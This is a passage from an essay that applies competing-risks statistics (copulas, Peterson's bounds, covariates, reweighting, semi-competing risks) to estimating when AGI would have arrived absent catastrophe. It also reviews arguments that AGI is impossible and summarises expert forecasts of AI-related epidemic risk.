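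The method fails if the share of escaped worlds is zero, because there are then no recorded arrivals to scale up. Schwarz and colleagues describe the theorem as requiring a copula that is nowhere constant, which rules out a share of zero.

### Clayton's formula and a sensitivity table

One common choice is the Clayton copula, which has a single number, θ, for the strength of the link:

K(u, v) = (u^−θ + v^−θ − 1)^(−1/θ)

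In the example above, with chances of 40% and 50%, θ = 2 gives a 33% chance of both. As θ approaches zero, the result approaches the product of the two chances, as under independence. As θ grows without limit, the formula approaches perfect positive dependence, and at θ = −1 it gives perfect negative dependence.

Let u(t) be the latent survival function for AGI, P(A > t), and let S(t) be the chance that neither event has happened by year t. With the Clayton copula, the share of worlds with AGI date t that have escaped catastrophe is (S/u)^(θ+1). Dividing the recorded arrivals by this share gives the rate at which u falls. If AGI has a constant rate a and the two events have a total rate s, then S(t) = exp(−st) and the recorded arrivals are a exp(−st), so

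−u′ u^(−θ−1) = a exp(−st) / S^(θ+1) = a exp(sθt)

Integrating both sides from 0 to t gives

u(t) = [1 + (a/s)(exp(sθt) − 1)]^(−1/θ)

Lo and Wilke (2022) give the general version in *A single risk approach to the semiparametric copula competing risks model*. It handles any pattern of rates and any copula of the same broad type, called Archimedean. They credit it to Rivest and Wells.

θ is hard to judge directly, but it is easier to think about in terms of Kendall's τ, a measure of correlation that depends only on the order of the dates. For two worlds picked at random, τ is the chance that the one with the earlier AGI date also has the earlier catastrophe date, minus the chance that it has the later one. For the Clayton copula, τ = θ/(θ + 2), so θ = 2 gives τ = 0.5, which means the two orders agree 75% of the time.

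The other way is to ask how soon AGI would have come in a world that a catastrophe has just ended. Under the Clayton copula, AGI's arrival rate in that world would have been 1 + θ times the rate in worlds still running. At θ = 2, the rate would have been 6% a year instead of 2%.

| θ | Kendall's τ | AGI's rate just after a catastrophe | AGI within 50 years | Median wait for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
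| −1 | −1 | 0% | 51.8% | 46 years |
| −0.5 | −0.33 | 1% | 58.0% | 39 years |
| 0 (independence) | 0 | 2% | 63.2% | 35 years |
| 2 | 0.50 | 6% | 73.0% | 28 years |
| 5 | 0.71 | 12% | 75.8% | 26 years |
| Toward infinity | Toward 1 | No limit | Toward 77.7% | Toward 23 years |

All six rows fit the same record, and the lowest and highest figures are Peterson's bounds. A figure below 63.2% requires negative dependence, meaning that catastrophes tend to strike worlds where AGI was still far off.

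A negative θ also implies that AGI was impossible in some worlds. At θ = −0.5 the latent survival function levels off at one ninth, so AGI would never have arrived in 11% of worlds. At θ = −1 it would never have arrived in a third of worlds, as in the impossibility model. For any θ of zero or more, AGI would always have arrived eventually. Someone who picks a value of θ to forecast dates is therefore also deciding whether AGI was sometimes impossible or only preempted, perhaps without meaning to.

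A forecaster could publish a table like this, using their own rates for AGI and catastrophe, instead of a single figure. Lo and Wilke prove that, for copulas that meet their conditions, including Clayton's, a higher θ always means an earlier latent date. A forecaster who is confident only that τ lies between 0 and 0.5 can therefore report a range of 63% to 73%. This range is narrower than Peterson's, but it is only as reliable as the argument for those two limits on τ.

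The strength of the link matters more than the choice of copula in this case. At τ = 0.5, the Clayton copula gives 73.0%, and two other common copulas, the Frank and the Gumbel, give 71.6% and 70.6%. The differences between copulas are larger in some of the medical examples below.

Some conclusions hold in every row of such a table. Zhang, Jung and Nam (2026), in *Bootstrap-Aggregated Method-of-Moments Estimation of the Copula Correlation Parameter for Marginal Survival Inference*, reanalysed a trial in which 1,054 adults with HIV took either the drug AZT alone or AZT with a second drug. During the trial, 284 got markedly worse or died, and 381 dropped out early, perhaps often because they were already getting worse. If dropping out is assumed to be independent of getting worse, the second drug cut the rate of getting worse by about half. If τ is assumed to be 0.8, it cut the rate by 31%,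 so the second drug helped under both assumptions. In the running example, the claim that the median wait for AGI is under 50 years also holds in every row.

No record can show which row is right. For the Clayton copula, the general formula turns any smooth record into a valid latent distribution for each event, whatever the value of θ. The record therefore cannot refute an assumed copula, just as it cannot refute independence, and it does not favor one assumption over the other. Lo and Wilke warn that assuming the wrong strength of dependence can badly bias the result.

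### Estimating the link from assumed shapes

Some statisticians try to estimate the strength of the link from the record itself, which requires more assumptions. Czado and Van Keilegom (2021), in *Dependent censoring based on copulas*, assume that the copula and both latent distributions each come from a known family of formulas. They prove that, under two conditions, the record determines every remaining parameter, including the strength of the link.

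The first condition is that two different members of the same family of latent distributions must not become indistinguishable at the very earliest or the very latest dates. Czado and Van Keilegom show that several standard families satisfy this condition, including the log-normal and the Weibull, whose rate can rise or fall steadily over time.

The second condition is that each event stops hiding the other at one of these extremes. For AGI, this could mean that almost none of the worlds with extremely early AGI dates had an even earlier catastrophe. The earliest recorded arrivals would then match the latent distribution of AGI dates. Since only one member of the family fits them, they determine the whole latent distribution, including the part that catastrophes hide. The same argument gives the latent distribution of catastrophe dates, and the overall survival function then gives the strength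 of the copula. Frank's copula always meets this condition, while Gumbel's and the normal copula meet it only for some latent distributions. Clayton's copula does not meet it, but Czado and Van Keilegom identify its strength in another way, provided that one event is far rarer than the other at very early dates.

Lo and Wilke need to assume a family of distributions for only one of the two events. They build on a procedure that Wang published in 2021 for an event with a constant latent rate. For each candidate value of θ, it calculates the implied latent distribution and checks whether the latent rate is constant. If only one value gives a constant rate, that value is the estimate.

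In the running example with the Clayton copula, θ = 2 fails the check because the implied latent rate of AGI rises from 2% at the start to 2.9% by year 50. Only θ = 0 passes, with a rate of 2% at every date. The procedure therefore selects independence between the dates, which implies that AGI would have arrived within 50 years in 63.2% of worlds.

With Gumbel's copula the same check rules out nothing. Its parameter, which I will write as g to keep it apart from Clayton's θ, runs from 1 for independence to infinity for a perfect positive link. The implied latent rate in the running example is

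0.03 × (2/3)^(1/g)

This rate is constant over time whatever g is. It equals 2% at independence and 2.45% at τ = 0.5, and approaches 3% as the link becomes perfect. These are the constant rates that Bedford and Meilijson found to be compatible with such a record. Two forecasters could therefore have the same complete file and both assume that AGI's latent rate is constant, yet reach different conclusions. The one who assumed a Clayton copula would be certain of 63.2%, while the one who assumed a Gumbel copula could say only that the figure was between 63.2% and 77.7%. The conditions in Lo and Wilke's theorem exclude Gumbel's copula, but the file contains no evidence that would rule it out.

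Schwarz and colleagues give other examples of different copulas that would produce the same record. Even if we knew both latent distributions and knew that the copula was symmetric, meaning that swapping its two inputs made no difference, the record would not determine it. In another family, one parameter controls the copula on one side of a dividing curve and a second parameter controls it on the other side. The record reflects the copula only along a single path, where both dates are equal, so if that path stays on one side, the record gives no information about the other parameter. They also cite a proof by Wang that, when both latent distributions are unknown, the record does not determine which copula is correct within the Archimedean type, which includes Clayton's, Frank's and Gumbel's.

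### How much the formulas matter in practice

Czado and Van Keilegom applied their method to 1,549 Black patients in the United States with localized pancreatic cancer, of whom 777 had died of the cancer and 772 were still alive or had died of something else. They fitted five copulas, including independence, with two families of latent distributions. The medians below, calculated from their fitted parameters, are how long a typical patient would have survived if the cancer were the only possible cause of death.

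| Copula | τ with log-normal dates | Median survival | τ with Weibull dates | Median survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0 | 26 months | 0 | 30 months |
| Clayton | 0.12 | 24 months | 0.00 | 30 months |
| Frank | 0.80 | 14 months | 0.30 | 25 months |
| Gumbel | 0.97 | 11 months | 0.98 | 13 months |
| Normal | 0.99 | 11 months | 0.99 | 13 months |

The estimated link ranges from none to almost perfect, and the longest median is nearly three times the shortest. The reported standard errors do not reflect this spread. With log-normal dates, the standard error of τ was 0.01 for both Clayton's copula and Gumbel's, although one estimate was 0.12 and the other 0.97. A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary with new patients, assuming the formulas are right.

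Czado and Van Keilegom prefer the log-normal version with Gumbel's copula because it fits the data best, much better than independence with log-normal dates. However, by Tsiatis's theorem, some independent model with latent distributions of another shape would fit at least as well. The poor fit of the independent log-normal model is therefore evidence against the combination of independence and log-normal dates, but does not show which of the two is wrong. A τ of 0.97 is also hard to believe as a medical finding. It would mean that the date when a patient would die of the cancer almost determines when the patient would otherwise leave the record, even though some patients left only because the study ended.

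Even when the formulas are right, the estimate can be poor. Zhang and colleagues simulated independent Weibull dates, so the true τ was zero. They then estimated τ by maximum likelihood, the standard method, which picks the parameters that make the data most probable. The estimate was 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.89. This doesn't contradict the proofs of identifiability, which concern unlimited data. With limited data, many strengths of dependence can fit almost equally well.

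Their own method instead matches a few summary figures, such as the share of each event and the average and spread of its recorded dates. It gave 0.005 in the same test. They report that it needs about 1,000 to 2,000 records to distinguish moderate links such as 0.3 and 0.5. The simulated dates in these tests came from the same families of formulas that the method assumes, so the tests show that it works when its assumptions are true. A forecaster would still need evidence that they are true of AGI.

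A more flexible model also needs assumptions about dependence. In *HACSurv*, Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2025) use a neural network to learn the copula from data, so the user does not have to choose between Clayton and Gumbel. They acknowledge that the true copula is not identifiable without assumptions, but argue that allowing for dependence still reduces error. They demonstrate this on synthetic data, where they know the true latent dates.

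### When both events can happen at once

The running example assumes that AGI and a catastrophe never arrive at the same instant. Gueye, Helali and Wade (2026), in *Max-Stable Survival Copulas under Dependent Censoring*, study models in which they can, and in which all dependence between their arrival times comes from such coincidences. The simplest version has three kinds of shock, which occur independently at constant rates. One kind brings AGI, another brings a catastrophe, and the third brings both at once.

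Suppose AGI and catastrophe are brought by independent shocks with constant rates. Shocks that bring only AGI occur at 2% a year, those that bring only a catastrophe at 0.6%, and those that bring both at 0.4%. If the historical record counts simultaneous arrivals as a separate category, it determines all three rates. AGI's latent rate is then 2% plus 0.4%, or 2.4% a year, so it would have arrived within 50 years in 69.9% of worlds had no catastrophe come first.

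If the archivist instead records coincidences as catastrophes, the record shows only two rates, 2% a year for AGI and 1% a year for catastrophe. The latent rate of AGI could be anywhere from 2% a year, if there were no coincidences, to 3%, if every recorded catastrophe was a coincidence. The chance that AGI would have arrived within 50 years is therefore between 63.2% and 77.7%, and more data would not narrow that range.

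Under the definitions used here, however, a coincidence counts as "AGI". The recorded 2% would then already include every shock that brings AGI, so 63.2% would be correct even though the dates are linked. The uncertainty would instead be about the catastrophe's latent rate, which could be anywhere from 1% to 3%, and the strength of the link, with τ anywhere from 0 to 0.67.

This precision comes from assuming that the dates have no other connection. The model doesn't fit a reckless society that is persistently more likely both to build AGI and to destroy itself, because recklessness would link the two dates without making them coincide.

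Gueye and colleagues do find a prediction that data could refute. If the rates of all three kinds of shock rise and fall in proportion, AGI must make up the same share of first events at every date. A file in which most early events were catastrophes and most later ones were AGI would contradict this. The running example fits the prediction, since AGI is always two thirds of first events. But the fit is weak evidence for their assumptions, because the near-miss model, in which AGI is always one year away when the catastrophe strikes, produces the same file.

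### Random signs

Roger Cooke proposed a different assumption, which he called "random signs", for maintenance crews who remove parts before they break. As Lindqvist describes it, a part gives some signal before it fails, such as a vibration, and the crew notices the signal with a probability that does not depend on the part's age. Formally, whether the crew removes the part before it fails is independent of when it would have failed.

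For AGI, the random signs assumption would hold if every project nearing success alarmed its rivals and a fixed share of these alarms led to a final war. A world on course for AGI in 2040 would then be as likely to be destroyed first as one on course for 2140. Unlike independence, random signs allows a strong link between the dates of war and AGI, because any war that comes first could come just before AGI would have arrived.

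If the assumption holds, the worlds that reach AGI are a fair sample of all worlds as far as AGI dates are concerned. We can therefore ignore the lost worlds and use the dates of the recorded arrivals:

G_A(t) = F_A(t) / F_A(∞)

Here, the latent chance of AGI by year t is the share of worlds where AGI has come first by that year, divided by the share where it ever comes first. In the running example, the first share is 51.8% at year 50 and the second is two thirds, so the latent chance is 77.7%.

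This is Peterson's upper bound, and the formula also gives the upper bound at every other date. No latent distribution can equal that bound at every date without ties, so the data in the file are inconsistent with random signs. Lindqvist writes that assumptions added to identify latent distributions "will always be non-testable", but the bounds in the same survey provide a test that random signs can fail.

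If every world in the file eventually has one event or the other, the test is that a larger share of the eventual catastrophes must have happened by any date than of the eventual AGI arrivals. This makes sense if catastrophes interrupt worlds on their way to AGI, since an interruption comes before the arrival it prevents. In the running example, half of the eventual catastrophes and half of the eventual arrivals have happened by year 23, so the example fails the test.

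Suppose AGI would arrive at a constant rate of 2% a year without catastrophes, and in a random third of worlds a catastrophe strikes exactly halfway to the AGI date. The median recorded catastrophe is then in year 17 and the median recorded AGI arrival in year 35. The random signs and independence assumptions fit these records equally well. Random signs correctly gives a 63.2% chance of AGI within 50 years without catastrophes. Independence gives 53.4%, because it treats worlds struck by a catastrophe as no nearer to AGI than those still running.

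Passing the test does not show that the random signs assumption is true, because a model with independent dates could have produced the same data. If every world in the data eventually has either AGI or a catastrophe, the assumption also implies that AGI is possible in all of them. A world that could never have AGI would be certain to suffer a catastrophe first, so the chance of interruption would depend on the AGI date, which the assumption does not allow.

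The random signs assumption also leaves little room for catastrophes unrelated to AI, such as asteroid impacts or natural pandemics. If these struck at a rate of 1% a year, a world that needed 10 years to reach AGI would have a 10% chance of being destroyed first, while one that needed 200 years would have an 86% chance. Under the assumption, these two chances must be equal.

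## Further observations that could narrow the answer

Tsiatis's theorem applies to a file that contains only dates and causes. The archivist could record more, such as how many weapons each world had, how far its AI research had got, and whether it had recovered from earlier disasters. Computer science may also offer reasons to think AGI possible or impossible. Under certain conditions, such evidence can narrow the estimate of when AGI would have arrived in ways that dates and causes alone cannot. A forecaster who can observe only one world, whose history is still under way, can meet few of those conditions.

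### Worlds that differ in measured ways

A covariate is a measured characteristic, such as a patient's age. Suppose the archivist records one covariate, the number of nuclear weapons in each world, and that weapons make a final catastrophe more likely but don't affect when AGI would arrive. Worlds with few weapons then show when AGI arrives if catastrophe seldom comes first.

The independence and impossibility models fit the running example equally well, but they make different predictions about worlds with other numbers of weapons. Here the impossibility model is in its equivalent form, where a third of worlds can never have AGI and face catastrophes at 3% a year, and the rest get AGI at 3% a year.

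| Weapons | AGI's rate in year 0, both models | Year 50, independent dates | Year 50, AGI impossible in a third of worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so no catastrophes | 2% | 2% | 0.9% |
| Usual number | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Enough to double the catastrophe rate | 2% | 2% | 2.7% |

If AGI is impossible in a third of worlds and nothing ever destroys those worlds, they make up a growing share of the worlds still running, so AGI's rate falls. With extra weapons they disappear faster, and the rate rises. Data from all three kinds of world could therefore distinguish the impossibility model from the independent one. By Tsiatis's theorem, some independent model fits the data from any one kind of world. But if the impossibility model is true, the independent models fitted to the three kinds give AGI three different latent distributions, which cannot be right if weapons have no effect on AGI.

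Heckman and Honoré (1989), in *The identifiability of the competing risks model*, gave conditions under which covariates overturn the theorem. They do not need a covariate that leaves one of the risks alone. Heckman and Taber, in *Econometric mixture models and more general models for unobservables in duration analysis*, set out the main version. Applied to AGI, it is

P(A > s and C > t, given x) = K(exp(−Z_A(s) φ_A(x)), exp(−Z_C(t) φ_C(x)))

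Here x stands for a world's measured characteristics, which multiply the rate of AGI by φ_A(x) and the rate of catastrophe by φ_C(x) at every date. Z_A and Z_C are the baseline rates added up over time, and K links the dates of AGI and catastrophe much as a copula does. K has to be smooth, strictly increasing and the same for all worlds. The two multipliers must also take every possible pair of positive values.

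Under these conditions the archivist can work out the whole joint distribution in three steps. First, the archivist compares AGI's rate in two kinds of world at the very start. No world has dropped out yet, so this gives the ratio of their AGI multipliers, and the same comparison works for catastrophe. Next, the archivist compares the share of worlds still running at one date across kinds with different pairs of multipliers. Each pair gives K at one point, and all the pairs together give all of K. Finally, the archivist looks at worlds where the catastrophe multiplier is close to zero. Catastrophe almost never comes before AGI there, so the share still running gives Z_A. The method allows for infinite dates, so it could in principle measure how often AGI is impossible.

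It takes at least two covariates to produce every possible pair of multipliers on the two risks. With only one, the pair moves along a curve as the covariate varies, and a curve cannot cover every pair. Heckman and Taber write that a single covariate would be enough if it affected the two risks differently and could take any value, but this looks like a slip.

The condition that the multipliers take every possible pair of values is also very demanding, since some worlds must be almost free of catastrophes. *The identifiability of the mixed proportional hazards competing risks model* (Abbring and Van den Berg, 2003) relaxes it for models in which the link comes from hidden factors that multiply each rate. The multipliers then need only fill some small region, so that each can vary a little without the other. But the hidden factors must have finite averages and be unrelated to the measured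 ones. *Identification of the Timing-of-Events Model with Multiple Competing Exit Risks* (Drepper and Effraimidis, 2015) builds on this result to study unemployed people, who may find a job or stop looking for one. Both outcomes are affected by skill and motivation, which a researcher cannot see. The requirement that hidden and measured factors be unrelated would fail for AGI if reckless societies also built more weapons.

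Abbring and Van den Berg also cover data on people observed through several spells, such as repeated periods of unemployment. Such data cannot exist for a world that has had a final catastrophe, because it has no second spell.

Another approach combines covariates with an assumed copula family. Hiabu, Lo and Wilke (2023), in *Identifiability and estimation of the competing risks model under exclusion restrictions*, use one covariate that affects only the first risk and another that affects only the second. Let π be the share of worlds still running at some date. Write π₁ and π₂ for how fast π changes with each covariate, and π₁₂ for how fast the effect of one changes with the other. For Clayton's copula, the strength of the link is then

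θ = π π₁₂ / (π₁ π₂) − 1

If the dates are independent, π is the product of the two latent survival functions and the formula gives θ = 0. If the assumptions hold, the formula must also give the same θ at every date and for every kind of world, so data in which θ varied would refute them. Data consisting only of dates can never refute a Clayton copula.

The method needs a great deal of data. Hiabu and colleagues simulated 500 samples of 100,000 records each, with a true Kendall's τ of 0.2. Nine in ten of the estimates fell between 0.206 and 0.236, slightly above the true value. Hiabu and colleagues also report that smaller samples gave very noisy or biased results. Heckman and Taber describe a more basic problem, giving an example of a model that is identifiable in the usual sense but that nobody can estimate consistently.

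*Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* makes weaker assumptions but identifies less. It assumes that two covariates affect the date of one event but not the other event or the dependence between the two. For AGI, these covariates might be computing power and the number of researchers. Changing either one alters the share of running worlds only through AGI's latent survival function. The unknown copula scales both effects by the same factor, which cancels when we divide one effect by the other. The data therefore identify the ratio of the two effects, and so whether they act in the same direction.

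So the archivist could learn that doubling the computing power does three times as much for AGI as doubling the number of researchers, but not when AGI would have arrived, because the latent distributions and the copula stay unidentified. In simulations with 5,000 records and a true ratio of 1, nine in ten estimates fell between 0.73 and 1.23 when the link was weak and between 0.54 and 1.55 when it was strong. For AGI, the condition is doubtful, because more computing power might well change the danger of catastrophe.

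Forecasters can observe only one world, and comparing countries does not make up for that. Countries differ in weapons and in research, but a final catastrophe would end the search for AGI in all of them, and AGI in one country counts as AGI for the world. Comparing decades does not help either, because neither AGI nor a final catastrophe has happened in any decade so far.

### Recorded progress toward AGI

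The dates of AGI and catastrophe may be linked because both depend on how advanced AI is. If the archivist has recorded how advanced it was, we can correct for this link with a method that medical statisticians developed for patients who leave a study.

In *Correcting for Noncompliance and Dependent Censoring in an AIDS Clinical Trial*, Robins and Finkelstein (2000) analyzed a trial where a large fraction of patients stopped their treatment or switched to the other one. They counted these patients as leaving the trial when they stopped or switched. Patients who switch may be sicker than those who don't, so they gave more weight to patients who stayed but whose recorded health made leaving likely. The weights come from a model, fitted separately for each treatment, that estimates a patient's chance of leaving from their recorded characteristics (Hsu and Taylor, 2009). With this correction,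 Robins and Finkelstein found evidence that the drug bactrim helped patients survive.

Suppose the archivist has 1,000 worlds still running in year 20, and AI research is slow in half of them and fast in the rest. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that catastrophes happen only in years 20 to 30 and AGI arrives only in years 30 to 40.

| | Slow progress | Fast progress | All worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
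| Running in year 20 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Ended by a catastrophe by year 30 | 50 | 250 | 300 |
| Got AGI by year 40 | 45 | 150 | 195 |
| Weight of each surviving world | 1.11 | 2 | |
| AGI by year 40 after weighting | 50 | 300 | 350 |

Half of the fast worlds survived, so each survivor counts as two worlds. Nine tenths of the slow worlds survived, so each survivor counts as 1.11. With these weights, AGI would have arrived by year 40 in 35% of worlds had there been no catastrophes. An archivist who ignored progress and assumed that the timing of AGI was independent of catastrophe would get 195 out of 700, or 27.9%. This is too low because catastrophes removed so many of the worlds nearest to AGI. Peterson's bounds run from 19.5% to 49.5%.

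Young and colleagues state two requirements for this calculation. The first is positivity, which means that some worlds with each recorded history must escape catastrophe. If all the fast worlds had ended by year 30, there would be no survivors to weight. The second is exchangeability, which they say must account for how each case changes over time. If the archivist recorded only the starting conditions, the method would need catastrophes to be unrelated to any later progress, and Young and colleagues say assumptions of this kind are often implausible.

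Exchangeability is the weak point for AGI. If the 250 fast worlds that ended had secret projects close to success, and 90% of them would have had AGI by year 40 instead of the 60% seen among the survivors, the true figure would be 42.5%, but the table would be the same. Recording progress narrows the question to whether anything unrecorded affects the dates of both AGI and catastrophe, which cannot be determined from the file.

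As of 2026, people measure AI progress by the computing power used in training, scores on standard tests, the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish on their own, and the share of AI research the systems do. All of these measures leave out things that could matter to a catastrophe. Companies and governments keep some of their best systems and methods private. A test stops measuring progress once systems get nearly everything right, so if two worlds both had perfect scores, one could be a year from AGI and the other thirty years. Nobody knows what value of any of these measures would mark the arrival of AGI.

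Public measures of progress toward AGI don't record what rivals believe. A government might start a war because its spies report that another country is about to build AGI. If such reports are right, catastrophes strike worlds that were nearer to AGI than the public measures suggested, and reweighting gives too late a date for AGI. If the spies are wrong at random, their reports don't bias the estimate.

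Even with perfect measures, a forecaster could not calculate the weights, because they depend on the chance of a catastrophe at each level of progress. The archivist gets that chance by counting how many worlds survived, but a forecaster has to estimate it by judgment. This judgment is still easier to debate than the strength of a copula, because people can reasonably discuss whether a world where AI does half of all research is more dangerous than one where it does a tenth.

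### Catastrophes from which a world recovers

Some catastrophes interrupt AI research without ending it. If a world collapses in year 20, rebuilds, and gets AGI in year 60, the archivist sees both dates. Medical researchers have similar data on relapse and death. They may have both dates for a patient who relapses and later dies, but a patient who dies first can never relapse. The statistician Jason Fine and colleagues named this situation "semi-competing risks" in 2001.

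In worlds that can recover from a collapse, AGI is like death in a medical study and a temporary collapse is like relapse. The archivist can still see AGI arrive after a collapse, but once AGI has arrived, can no longer see when the world would have collapsed without it. Kosorok, Fine and colleagues call the region where the nonfatal event comes first the "upper wedge". Both dates are known there, so the dependence between them is visible. The researchers specify the joint distribution for that region and use it to estimate the separate distributions of both events. However, *Regression Analysis based on semi competing risks data* notes that if the dependence is left completely unspecified, the distribution of the nonfatal event, here the collapse, is still not identifiable.

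The archivist could use the wedge to estimate Slud and Rubinstein's ρ, the ratio of AGI's rate in lost worlds to its rate in running ones. Suppose recoverable collapses are rare, and AGI arrives at 3% a year in worlds that have been through one and 2% a year in the others. If final catastrophes strike the same sort of worlds as recoverable collapses do, ρ is 1.5, and in the running example AGI would have arrived within 50 years in 66.5% of worlds.

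This comparison has two problems. Final catastrophes may strike different sorts of worlds than collapses do, for example ones with more advanced weapons. Collapses also do damage, so the AGI date that the archivist sees is not the date there would have been without the collapse. In the world that collapsed in year 20 and got AGI in year 60, if the collapse set research back 20 years and changed nothing else, AGI would otherwise have come in year 40. If the setback was 10 years, AGI would have come in year 50, and if it was 30 years, in year 30. A low rate of AGI after collapses could therefore mean that collapses tend to happen in worlds already behind in research, or that the damage delays AGI. Telling these apart requires an independent estimate of the damage.

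Research has recovered from past wars and epidemics, so forecasters have some evidence about how much damage catastrophes do to it. But no collapse has yet been followed by AGI, so they have no data on how long AGI takes to arrive after one. If AI research suffered a large setback and then recovered, forecasters would learn how quickly it can restart. They still would not know whether worlds that suffer final catastrophes are unusually close to AGI.

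### Arguments that AGI cannot be built

A proof that AGI is impossible would show that it would never have arrived in any world, including those where a catastrophe came first. Tsiatis's theorem does not restrict this kind of evidence, because the evidence does not come from arrival dates.

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* to have a proof, or something close to one, that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". This means that the computing time needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could keep up. If they are right, AGI is physically possible but not feasible to build, at least by learning from examples, which is the only approach the result covers.

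The proof concerns a learning method that receives examples of situations and how people respond to them. The method has to find a program, no longer than a set limit, whose responses are noticeably better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues connect this to a problem that computer scientists already know to be hard. In that problem, we get a set of inputs, each with a yes or no answer. We are told that either some short, fast program predicts every answer or no short program does meaningfully better than tossing a coin, and we have to decide which is true. If the learning method worked, we could solve this problem by running the method on the inputs and checking whether the program it found beat chance. They conclude that the learning method cannot exist.

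Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, replies that this step needs a method that works on any data, but data on human behaviour has structure, just as photographs do. A record of human chess moves, for example, follows the rules of chess. A method could learn from people and still fail on the hard problem, so the proof shows only that some functions are unlearnable, which was well known. Guerzhoy also points out that replacing "AGI" in the proof with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a standard collection of labelled photographs, would not change the mathematics, yet computers had learned to recognise those images well by 2012.

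The objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands, but Guerzhoy considers ways to repair it. One idea is that people can carry out any algorithm, and some algorithms cannot be learned from their inputs and outputs. But people usually need pen and paper for long algorithms, and learning may become much easier if the examples include the intermediate steps. Some human outputs really are unlearnable, such as messages encrypted with a secret random key, but nobody would say AI had fallen short of people because it could not guess the key. A repaired proof would need to find something unlearnable that also matters.

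It would also have to account for the assumptions built into learning systems. Some designs suit particular kinds of data, as convolutional networks suit images, and a design that suits human behaviour might succeed where a blind search would take impractically long. Guerzhoy accepts that we may never find such a design, and does not claim to have proved that AGI is achievable.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a different argument in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such systems mathematically in a form that a computer could run. Even if the second claim is true, their conclusion about AGI in the sense used here also requires that a machine must model the brain to do the brain's work. That isn't true of all such work, since pocket calculators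 do arithmetic without modelling a brain.

In 2025 and 2026, AI systems that learn from examples wrote complex software and proved new mathematical theorems. The proof by van Rooij and colleagues would rule out these achievements just as it would rule out recognising images, so they strengthen Guerzhoy's objection. They do not rule out a future proof about some narrower part of human work. Against Landgrebe and Smith, they show that much demanding intellectual work does not require a model of the brain. However, mathematics has exact rules and answers that a computer can check, so success there is weaker evidence than success in work such as negotiating or running a company would be.

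Van Rooij and colleagues might not be persuaded by any of this, since they describe the AI systems people can build in the short run as "at best decoys" of human cognition. That is a reasonable position about whether AI helps us understand the mind. But a decoy that could do essentially all the intellectual work people can do would be AGI under the definition used here, however it worked internally.

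A forecaster can use this evidence to update the earlier 10% prior that AGI is impossible, made up of 2% for physically impossible, 5% for never affordable and 3% for given up for good. If the forecaster thinks AI as capable as that of 2026 was half as likely to appear if AGI is physically impossible or never affordable as if AGI is possible, and equally likely if people are going to give up, the three figures become 1.0%, 2.6% and 3.1%, and the total falls to 6.7%. The "half as likely" is a judgment, and someone who expected AI to do well at mathematics and then stall would choose a ratio nearer to one.

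Evidence about whether AGI is possible and affordable does more to help us judge whether it could ever arrive than estimate when it would. Even a proof that it is possible and affordable would rule out neither the independence model nor the near-miss model, because AGI always arrives eventually in both.

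## What AI forecasters have assumed about progress and catastrophe

Nobody can measure the link between the date of AGI and the date of a catastrophe, so forecasters have to use causal reasoning to argue for its sign and strength. Some writers on AI have done this openly, while others have given dates for AGI that depend on an unstated assumption about the link.

### Causes that would link the two dates

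Fast technical progress could bring both AGI and catastrophe sooner. A society that advances quickly in AI may reach AGI early, but along the way its AI systems may help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The two dates would then be positively correlated, with catastrophes tending to come early in worlds where AGI would also have come early.

The most detailed estimates of this kind concern epidemics. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which reports forecasts by 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first overall and then under 13 scenarios about what AI could do. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% overall, and at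 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if, in that same scenario, AI companies stopped users from getting around their models' restrictions and the law made sellers of synthetic DNA screen their customers.

Some of the experts may have raised their forecasts because success on the virology test would be a sign of fast progress in general, not because they thought AI would help anyone cause an epidemic. Either reason would count as dependence, which covers any statistical link. A bigger problem is that COVID-19 killed far more than 100,000 people without stopping AI research, so the fivefold ratio applies to final catastrophes only if it also holds for much worse events.

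The ratio may be too high even for epidemics. Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. If the conditional forecasts were right, the risk should have been about 1.5% from then on. Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 77 forecasters for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The forecasters' median estimate was still 0.3%, for a slightly broader kind of outbreak. They then learned the results of a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks needed to reconstruct a virus. Of the novices with access to AI, 5.2% completed the three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. The median estimate fell to 0.2%. The forecasters put the risk at 0.7% when asked to imagine a later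 trial in which AI raised the success rate fivefold. Their first estimates varied widely, with the middle half running from 0.005% to 1%.

Even if the yearly risk of catastrophe is five times as high in some worlds as in others, the AGI forecast may not change much. Suppose half of all worlds are slow, with AGI arriving at 1% a year and final catastrophes at 0.3%, and the other half are fast, with AGI at 4% and catastrophes at 1.5%. Within each kind, the two dates are independent. After 50 years, AGI has come first in 52.4% of all worlds and a catastrophe in 18.3%. Without catastrophes, AGI would have arrived in 62.9%. A forecaster who did not know about the two kinds and assumed independence would estimate that last figure at 59.9%, which is only 3 points too low. Peterson's range for this record is 18 points wide.

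The error is larger if the approach of AGI causes the catastrophe. Suppose that in the running example half of the catastrophes, picked at random, struck one year before AGI would have arrived, and the rest were unrelated to AGI. Without the catastrophes, AGI would have arrived within 50 years in 70% of worlds, not the 63% calculated by assuming independence.

### Attacks on a rival who is close

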